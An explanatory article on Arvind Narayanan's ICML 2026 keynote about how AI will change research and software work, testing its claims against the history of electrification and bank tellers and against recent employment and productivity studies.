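# "What will be left for us to work on?": Arvind Narayanan's ICML 2026 keynote and the evidence for its claims

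## The talk, its speaker and its argument

*What will be left for us to work on?* is an invited talk that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave on 9 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. It is about how AI researchers should prepare for AI that does more and more of their work. Narayanan argued that AI changes work slowly, that no achievement inside a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of a job, and that people will spend less effort building systems and more effort evaluating and steering them.

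ICML is one of the main AI research conferences. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts in-person attendance at 20,456 on the opening day, compared with a total of more than 8,000 the year before, and registration had sold out for the first time. Narayanan, one of six invited speakers, had an hour in Hall C, with an overflow room. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a newsletter post of 13 July, contains the slides and a lightly edited transcript.

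### The speaker

Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, where he directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. The talk is based on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though their effects were enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they expect it to transform the economy through slow adoption, as electricity did.

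He also leads *SAgE*, a Princeton University group that evaluates AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or browsing the web, over many steps towards a goal. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to the company's model, Claude, with little explanation, and Claude tested one setting after another until it isolated the debugging flag responsible. That took about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days. A scaffold is the software that makes a model an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an example.

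Much of the SAgE group's work concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Its CORE-Bench has 270 tasks drawn from 90 scientific papers. In each task, an AI agent gets the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

Narayanan knows at first hand how fast a hard test can become an easy one, which gives some authority to what he says about evaluation. He also has a stake in the answer, because he and Kapoor are turning the essay into a book and he expects growth in the kind of work his own group does. At ICML he suggested that evaluation might take up around half of the conference. The framework also partly determines what the group measures. In a Stanford seminar two months earlier, *Adapting to the Transformation of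 Knowledge Work* (Narayanan, 2026), he reasoned that if the true bottlenecks (the slowest necessary steps, which limit the whole process) lie downstream of AI's capabilities, then existing evidence focuses too much on capability. He offered his group's measurements as a way to fill the gap. These are reasons to check his claims about pace against numbers that other people collected. Some people also think the framework is wrong. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who have debated him and Kapoor in public, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress.

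### What the audience was worried about

Narayanan had spent years writing about how lawyers or journalists should adapt to AI. He told the audience that, ironically, AI researchers and programmers had been the first to face the question.

The evidence for that was recent. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code and ignores quality. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent thought that AI made their work between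 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR put the question, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. The sample was self-selected, and in METR's own experiment in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. The answers are still a fair guide to what worries the respondents, because they show what people believe about their own work.

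Anthropic's essay also popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), which means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. A modest example would be a model that proposes changes to its own architecture, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that help. In the full version, which Anthropic says it has not reached, a system would design and develop its successor without people. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the term "erupted on social media" after the essay appeared. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the company's figures on code show a helpful technology but no "great leap".

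People inside the companies felt this mood too. The essay quotes one Anthropic employee who described days when everything runs well and the thought comes that "nothing I do matters". Valence Labs' *Reflections on ICML 2026* (2026), an attendee's account, notes that submissions to the conference had nearly doubled in a year, predicts a stream of papers written by AI, and asks where human researchers fit in. The worry persisted into November, when the Stanford theorist Reingold (2026) admitted in *A Subversive Message of Hope* that he shared many of his colleagues' fears. He warned them, much as Narayanan had, against assuming that the next technical breakthrough will settle the fate of their field.

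### Replace or amplify

Narayanan presented the practical question as a choice between two old stories about AI. In the first, AI will take over all of the audience's work within a few years. If so, perhaps the right response is to build wealth quickly, before one's skills lose their value. He said that many people in Silicon Valley have chosen this path, and mentioned the "permanent underclass" meme, a half-joking fear of being left behind. In the second story, which he believes, AI greatly amplifies what people can do, so now is the best time to build skills, above all those that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgment.

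He argues for the second path by considering what happens to someone who bets wrongly on replacement. If AI turns out to amplify instead, that person will have spent perhaps the best years in history for acquiring skills on pursuing money.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who spends those years on skills that AI then replaces has missed out on the savings, and Narayanan did not weigh that loss against the other. The comparison depends on how likely each future is, so his argument depends on the rest of the talk, where he tries to show that replacement is unlikely. The two responses also overlap more than they seem to, since a well-paid job in AI research can build both savings and skills. He did say that people may place themselves anywhere on a spectrum between the camps.

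One reader, commenting under the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, called the choice a false dichotomy. The reader argued that software may still be buggy and spy on its users whether people or AI write it, because corporations decide what it is for. The reader also objected that Narayanan praises taste and judgment without saying how anyone would acquire them. The first objection is somewhat off topic, since Narayanan was advising researchers on their careers, though he also said that the community's response matters to everyone and that giving in without setting boundaries would feed a political backlash. The second is harder to answer, because Narayanan already had the judgment when he offered his own habits as advice, such as mastering a task before handing it to AI.

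### Three arguments and a condition

The body of the talk has three parts. Narayanan first argued that the framework of *AI as Normal Technology* is a correct and useful way to think about AI's effects, "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future effects look very different from past ones. He gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. He then argued that researchers should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put them all out of work. Finally, he argued that jobs will look radically different and people will have to adapt a great deal. He said the goal should be "co-superintelligence", in which people work with AI to far exceed today's human performance while staying in control.

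The first argument covers only the time before any discontinuity. Every figure on jobs and adoption to date could fit the framework, and a discontinuity could still come next year without proving it wrong. A researcher anxious about next year therefore has to look to the second argument for reassurance. If the second argument fails, the first is still true but offers little comfort.

Narayanan's confidence also varied. Towards the end of the second part he said that there is "no world" in which a decision inside an AI company's laboratory puts everyone out of work. Moments later he described a gradual transition, with people deciding how AI gets used, as "not guaranteed", and in closing he accepted that human control might become impossible in some distant future. The more cautious statements are easier to defend, because his reasons depend on slow institutions and political choices, and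 both can change.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

All three parts of the talk distinguish verifiable tasks from other tasks. A task is verifiable if a machine can easily check whether it has been done successfully, as with making a program run faster. Anthropic gives each new model a task of this kind, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model while ensuring that the code still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

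An open-ended task, such as the same essay's example "What should the team build next quarter?", has no agreed automatic check, and part of the work is deciding what would count as success. Narayanan claims that AI remains much better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, and that technical skills tend to involve verifiable tasks. In a July interview excerpted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he went further, saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, which leaves people the work where part of the job is figuring out what to do next.

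AI should improve faster on tasks whose results are easy to check, because a system can try many variants and keep those that score well. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues that benchmark makers have to choose tasks that they can specify precisely and score automatically, and that such tasks are "also precise enough to optimize for". Benchmarks are therefore almost bound to sample verifiable tasks, and a rising score is weak evidence of progress on other work. Scores can also understate ability, as when an agent that could do the task gets stuck on a website's CAPTCHA. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which Narayanan co-authored, propose supplementing benchmarks with long, messy real-world tasks, few enough for people to study each result closely.

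The line between the two is not sharp. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000 of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule before the agents started, so by the definition above the task was largely verifiable, although Anthropic calls the project open-ended. OpenAI drew a similar line in September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated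 "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If people can turn most of research into scored problems of this kind, the distinction protects much less work from automation than Narayanan suggests.

### Reception, and the evidence that bears on each claim

The public response was friendly and fairly small. AIhub (2026) records that ICML posted about the talk on the day, and Machine Learning Times' *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) reprinted the opening of the newsletter post. Narayanan wrote that the reception had thrilled him. One commenter, who works with large enterprises, broadly agreed with the talk and added that automating one task often exposes broken handoffs and unclear ownership around it, so the limit may be how quickly institutions can reorganise.

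On a slide in a World Bank presentation, Narayanan matched each stage of a technology's spread with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for new AI methods, uplift studies (comparisons of people's work with and without the tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final reorganisation of work. His first argument is about pace, so it depends most on evidence about the later stages: the history of earlier technologies, figures on employment and productivity, and measurements of whether agents are reliable enough to use. All of these kinds of evidence have flaws. METR points out that randomised trials are well controlled but very expensive and hard to translate into the quantities people care about, while data from wide deployment suffer from selection effects.

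Economic statistics offer little help in testing the second argument, because it concerns an event that has not happened. The closest evidence is on whether agents can already do open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the test that Narayanan announced in Seoul, describe that evidence as thin. The companies' records of how much of their own research AI does are also relevant. So are AI's recent results in mathematics, because Narayanan counts creativity among the main barriers. Evidence on the third argument comes from experiments on how people perform and learn with AI, and from the present state of evaluation and peer review. This evidence describes today's work, but his prediction covers the next decade or two.

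## What earlier technologies show about the pace of change

Narayanan bases his claim that AI changes work slowly on economic history. In his account, electricity went through three steps: scientists worked out the principles, inventors built appliances that used them, and people gradually adopted the appliances. He and Kapoor use four stages for AI, and he illustrates each with software engineering in the transcript in AI as Normal Technology.

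In the first stage, methods and capabilities, language models get better at writing code. In the second, companies turn that ability into products such as coding agents. In the third, early adoption, programmers began with "vibe coding", which means accepting what the model writes with little checking, found that it was a poor way to make production software, and worked out more careful methods. The last stage is adaptation, in which people rearrange organisations, jobs and laws around the technology. Narayanan says that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software. He guesses that if agents could one day write ten-million-line programs without bugs, every team could have custom software, companies might write their own, and there might be little need for software firms.

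The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also gives reasons for delay that do not depend on history. Products improve through use, but people limit how fast this happens when mistakes could do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar process, because each larger trial had to be safe. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but did not help on the ward.

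In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their core thesis as a very weak claim. The thesis is that a long chain of causes separates better AI from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. A reader can accept this and still doubt that the last stage takes decades. That timescale is a separate forecast, and Narayanan's main evidence for it in Seoul was the electrification of factories.

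### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In Narayanan's brief account, factory owners replaced steam with electric power and it "did not work". It took 40 years to develop the approach that worked, which was to deliver power wherever it was needed and reorganise the factory around the assembly line. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which reconstructs the change from what engineers wrote at the time, gives a more complicated account.

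In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop work in a whole room.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing the engine this way could pay, especially where cheap water power lay some distance from the mill, so it is too strong to say that it "did not work". But the gains were small. Even factories that went further, and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, typically saved only 20 to 25% of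 their coal. Fuel was about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, called unit drive. Owners could now place machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time moving materials. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. A faulty motor stopped only one machine. The engineering professor F. B. Crocker, summing up manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

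So some engineers and manufacturers understood the main advantage less than 20 years after the first motor, and most of the remaining delay had other causes. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built machines to run from belts. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak load. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and cheap power from large utilities became widely available only over the following decade. Few owners would scrap equipment that worked, so utilities found it easier to sell unit drive to firms building new plants. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

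This weakens the comparison with AI somewhat. Much of the 40 years was spent on power stations and new machine tools, which belong to the framework's earlier stages rather than to adaptation. AI reaches offices through computers and networks they already have. Owners' reluctance to scrap a working arrangement and the time it takes to learn a new one probably apply better to AI. Electricity suppliers also did more than Narayanan suggests. He said it was not the electric utility's job to work out how to reorganise factories, but in 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. AI companies have a similar reason to help their customers reorganise.

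### What the dynamo can and cannot predict

According to Devine's figures, output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. The economic historian Paul David made the delay in electricity's productivity gains famous. His *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) found a strong association between the surge of the 1920s and the spread of unit drive. David was trying to explain why computers, as the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He argued that dynamos had once shown the same pattern, and that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulation before it raises productivity.

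Arithmetic explains part of the delay. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after adoption passes the halfway mark. In a simplified version, suppose a new method cuts unit costs by a fraction c, and a share s of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − cs, and productivity grows at the rate cs′/(1 − cs), where s′ is the speed at which s is rising. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, s′ peaks when s is one half. The denominator is still shrinking then, so growth peaks a little later. Productivity growth would therefore be weak in the early years whether the technology's eventual effect was large or small.

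Some economists objected that computers were spreading too fast for the comparison with the dynamo to hold. David replied that the capacity of the motors driving tools and machines had grown by 26.2% a year relative to all factory power between 1899 and 1914, while computers' share of the services from business equipment had grown by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He warned readers not to make much of the match, which could well be a coincidence. He used the dynamo to argue that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but he did not think it showed that a surge had to come or when one would, because that depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made.

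Narayanan draws a forecast from the same history, telling his audience that people will have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now". David says that changes of this kind typically take decades, so the forecast is a reasonable starting point. But the dynamo mainly shows how a powerful technology can have little effect for a long time. That is not enough to predict how long AI will take, particularly when some of the old causes of delay are missing.

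### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Narayanan also used history to argue that automation need not reduce employment. He said that people who expect job losses believe there is a fixed amount of work, an assumption economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. One of his examples was the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks then opened more branches, which still needed tellers.

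The example is best known from the economist James Bessen, whose *Toil and Technology* (2015) argued that new technology was moving workers into new jobs more than it was replacing them. Between 1985 and 2002, according to the summary in Econlife (2015), the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000. The number of tellers grew by only about 5%, so it would be fairer to say that employment held up. According to Bessen's article, which ATM Marketplace reprinted, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Together, those figures imply a fall of about 7% in the number of urban tellers, so the new branches alone offset most of the loss but not all of it.

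The number of bank tellers appears to have fallen sharply since 2010. A University of Michigan account of the cash machine puts it at about 600,000 that year, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. If the two counts are comparable, more than 40% of the jobs disappeared in 15 years. The Bureau attributes the decline to people banking online and depositing cheques by phone, which means banks need fewer branches, and to newer machines doing more of the work in the remaining branches.

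In *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) argues that people usually tell only half of the cash machine story. He says that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" is what displaces workers (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks inside a branch, while the phone gave customers less reason to go there.

This makes the example less reassuring, but it fits the framework rather well. Tellers kept their jobs while banks fitted ATMs into their existing way of working, and lost them when banking itself changed. That change is adaptation, the stage Narayanan says has hardly begun for AI. If AI follows the same course, steady employment in the early years is weak evidence of what will happen later.

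Bessen's later work supports the same conclusion. An industry adds jobs only if growth in its output more than offsets the fall in labour per unit. During the 19th century, machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, according to the World Economic Forum's (2016) account of his research. The number of weaving jobs still rose, because output grew more than fiftyfold. *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen's study of American textiles, steel and cars over two centuries, found that automation first added jobs because cheaper goods sold in far greater quantities. Once buyers had about as much as they wanted, further automation cut employment.

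### Ten thousand times as many programmers

Narayanan's other long-run example is programming. He said that since the days of machine code, successive waves of tools have each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, and employment in software engineering has grown "by a factor of something like 10,000". He attributed the increase in jobs to the vast growth in the amount of code there is to write.

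He gave no starting year or head count, and the multiple depends almost entirely on both. Growth of 10,000-fold produces a million programmers if the count starts at 100, and ten million if it starts at 1,000. Any occupation that began within living memory will show an enormous multiple if the count starts early enough. Employment clearly grew a great deal while the tools improved, which refutes the simple idea that a tenfold gain in productivity must remove nine jobs in ten.

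It is harder to say how much the tools contributed. Computers became far cheaper and spread into nearly every business over the same period, which would have raised the demand for software anyway. Bessen's industries also grew for a century or more before they shrank, so a long rise does not show that demand is unlimited. Narayanan may be right that people would still want a great deal more software if it were cheap enough, but that is a judgement about future demand, and the number 10,000 provides little support for it.

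### New tasks that AI could also do

None of these earlier technologies could take over the new tasks it created, but AI might. A power loom could weave, but it could not do the new jobs that cheap cloth created in selling, design or bookkeeping, so displaced workers could move into them. A system that can learn most kinds of mental work might learn the new tasks about as quickly as people do, in which case past recoveries in employment would be a poor guide. Oks shares some of this worry. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reproduces, he says he is optimistic about the human future but does not think it is worth "leaning on the history of past technologies for comfort".

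Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that once people automate something, its cost and value tend to fall relative to human labour, and people move to tasks that nobody has automated yet, some of which may not exist today. They conclude that human labour would not be superfluous even if AI eventually did everything people do now. As stated, this argument assumes the point in dispute, that there will always be valuable tasks that AI cannot yet do more cheaply than people.

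Narayanan gave a better reply in the July interview that Kling excerpts. He expects people to keep the tasks that nobody can specify precisely, because of "unknown unknowns". Organisations can't test a system on situations that nobody has foreseen, so they will be reluctant to hand such work over. This argument could hold even if AI is good at the work, but it depends on organisations staying cautious, and one that sees a rival save money by taking the risk may decide to take it too.

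Much therefore depends on how long it takes to automate a new task. If it takes more than two decades of trials, as with driving, people have time to move into the task and build careers, but if it takes a few months, they do not. The essay contains evidence for both possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" on which each advance in AI methods reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new, and they note that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program. But they argue that the effort has not fallen in this way for consequential work that is hard to simulate, where errors do serious harm. Workers are thus best protected in areas such as medicine and driving, and less protected in the many office tasks where a mistake is easy to correct.

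### A billion users

Measured by number of users, AI has not spread slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. In October, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. One count is weekly and the other monthly, and many people will be in both.

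Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such counts don't measure how much people use a product. A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week averaged over all workers. The survey put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. It also found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot and that its buyers may have used it for more hours.

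Those points are fair for 2024, but the figures are more than two years old and predate the wide use of coding agents. Narayanan also relied on them in his World Bank slides. At least in software, the leading firms no longer use AI lightly, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. The claim that change is slow must now rest on the time reorganisation takes.

Electrification offers some evidence that a technology's makers can adopt it well before other companies do. Devine thinks General Electric's plant in Schenectady was probably the first large factory to give groups of machines their own motors, in the early 1890s. General Electric made electrical equipment, so it had a strong reason to go first. Most American manufacturers took another two or three decades to do the same. AI companies' use of their own products may likewise be a poor guide to when hospitals or insurers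 will follow.

It is less clear how anyone would know that adaptation had begun. Narayanan's examples, such as software firms becoming unnecessary, describe the end of the process. His slides list economic indicators for measuring adaptation, but on David's arithmetic, productivity growth peaks only after a technology is more than halfway adopted, so those indicators would give little warning.

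## What job and productivity data show

Software engineering is Narayanan's main evidence about the present. He treats programmers' jobs as an early sign of what other professions can expect, because programmers adopted agents unusually early and few regulations slowed them down. In Seoul, he said the data completely contradict the worry that if agents make engineers ten times as productive, a company will need only a tenth as many. His explanation is that coding was never most of the job.

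### Deciding, executing and delivering

In the keynote transcript published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides software work into three layers. People decide what to build, which means understanding customers, planning and writing a specification. They execute the plan by coding and debugging. Then they deliver the result, which means testing it, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to answer for it. He says that AI compresses only the execute layer, which was "maybe one-third of the work to begin with". In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call this a sandwich and add that engineers switch between the layers throughout a project rather than completing them in sequence.

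OpenAI's system won a coding tournament in Tokyo. In a passage that Kling excerpts, the writer Kai Williams notes that contestants get well-specified tasks and only have to submit code that passes automated tests. Winning is therefore no evidence that an agent could organise a focus group or negotiate with colleagues over how to release a new version.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the effect on the whole job. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

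1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is one third and s is 10, the work takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 of the original time, making it about 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the work would be only 1.5 times as fast. A company with a fixed amount of software to build would need about 70% as many engineers if coding became ten times as fast, and 67% if it were instant. Either would be a large cut, but much smaller than a cut to a tenth of the engineers.

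The one-third figure has no clear source. Narayanan gave no calculation for it, though he cited a 2019 paper for the claim that writing code is not the bottleneck. That paper, *Today was a Good Day* by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers and found that they spend little time on development. It also summarised earlier studies, which had put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time.

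Newer surveys disagree almost as much, partly because they count different activities. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who spent about 11% of the week coding and 9% debugging. Only 8% of those invited gave complete answers, and the company was in the middle of a security push. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of their time writing code and 14% debugging. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites more than 60% for a broad category that includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

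| Estimate | Share of work | Speed-up of the whole if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the studies Meyer and colleagues summarised | 9% | 1.10 times |
| Coding and debugging, Kumar and colleagues | about 20% | 1.25 times |
| Narayanan's figure | one third | 1.50 times |
| Coding and debugging, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 43% | 1.75 times |
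| Highest in the studies Meyer and colleagues summarised | 61% | 2.56 times |

One third is a reasonable middle value, but the argument is much weaker at the top of the range, where a company with a fixed amount to build could build it with 40% of its engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that AI has already largely compressed the execute layer, so even perfect coding would change little further. If that layer had been a third of the job and had become ten times as fast, it would now take up about 5% of the working week. The 21 developers still reported spending 43% of their time on it, although they used AI most for writing code, testing and debugging. The sample is tiny, and they may have filled the time they saved with more coding. Still, AI may be able to compress this layer further than the essay suggests.

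The nearly tenfold gain that Narayanan attributes to each earlier wave of programming tools is also hard to reconcile with coding being a fixed third of the job. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if at least 90% of the work gets faster. Perhaps coding was 90% of the job in the days of machine code, or perhaps the older tools also sped up deciding and delivering. If they did, AI might too.

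### From code to finished software

The best evidence for the sandwich comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions meant for users) by 30%.

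Narayanan and Kapoor slightly misreport this result by pairing the 30% rise in releases with an eightfold rise in lines of code. The eightfold rise came from agents that work alongside the developer, which raised releases by only 20%. The 30% rise came from all three generations together, which raised lines of code about seventeenfold, so the gap is even wider than they describe.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. For example, if a stage gives equal weight to code X and human effort H, both starting at 1, its output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If H stays at 1, output cannot rise by more than 26%, however much code the agents write.

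Part of the gap may exist because agents can produce long-winded code, so a line or a commit may represent less than it used to. The gap may also be partly due to the study leaving out software that companies build for internal use. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most software engineers work in-house at firms outside the software industry.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted). Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

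AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers did not seem to be gaming the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and the extra ones were more often new features and bug fixes. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

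The study gives more reason to doubt Narayanan's claim that AI is not compressing the deliver layer. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company coped mainly by having people check less. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Even so, developers did not reverse changes more often than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that shipping important code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a company's existence, because AI is still too unreliable. The numbers from this company don't show such damage, but they wouldn't reflect a security hole that nobody had found. Narayanan and Kapoor cite logs from open-source developers in which code that AI wrote with little supervision introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the human rate. Those developers volunteered their logs, so they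 may not be typical. He and colleagues do show that a company can reduce its checking if it is willing to take the risk.

Developers' reports also suggest that the savings reach beyond coding. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers in a follow-up survey said they spent less time writing code. On average, respondents reported saving some time on every task except reviewing. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31% said an agent's main value was speed on their usual tasks, and 30% said it was help with unfamiliar code or technologies. "I can try things that I was scared to try", one wrote. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out gains from taking on new ones.

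### Layoffs and hiring

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three rounds of layoffs that companies or the press attributed to AI. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited better AI models. But the firm had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

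In the talk, Narayanan said that every company they had looked at was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. The essay's account of Intuit doesn't quite match this, because the company's chief executive did the opposite. Financial pressure also doesn't rule out AI as a cause of job cuts, since a struggling firm has more reason than most to find out how many workers it can do without.

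Narayanan and Kapoor's broader evidence is stronger. In March 2025, New York began asking companies to state in their legally required layoff notices whether automation had contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, and its cuts affected 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of it. They take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories, but people lost their jobs whether or not those beliefs were correct.

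Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. Firing people is expensive and loses knowledge, so a firm that needs fewer engineers can hire fewer and wait for others to leave. The most useful figure in the essay is therefore an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of coders was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than expected without AI. Over three years, that would leave employment about 9% lower than it would have been without AI. The method doesn't count self-employed people, so some of the apparent loss may be engineers who started their own firms.

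Employment can be below that path and still reach a record high. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the number of software developers had reached a new high after three years of AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median pay at $135,980 in May 2025, and expects the number of developers, quality analysts and testers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. It expects 3.5% growth for all jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). However, the agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes AI's possible effects on employment as "highly uncertain".

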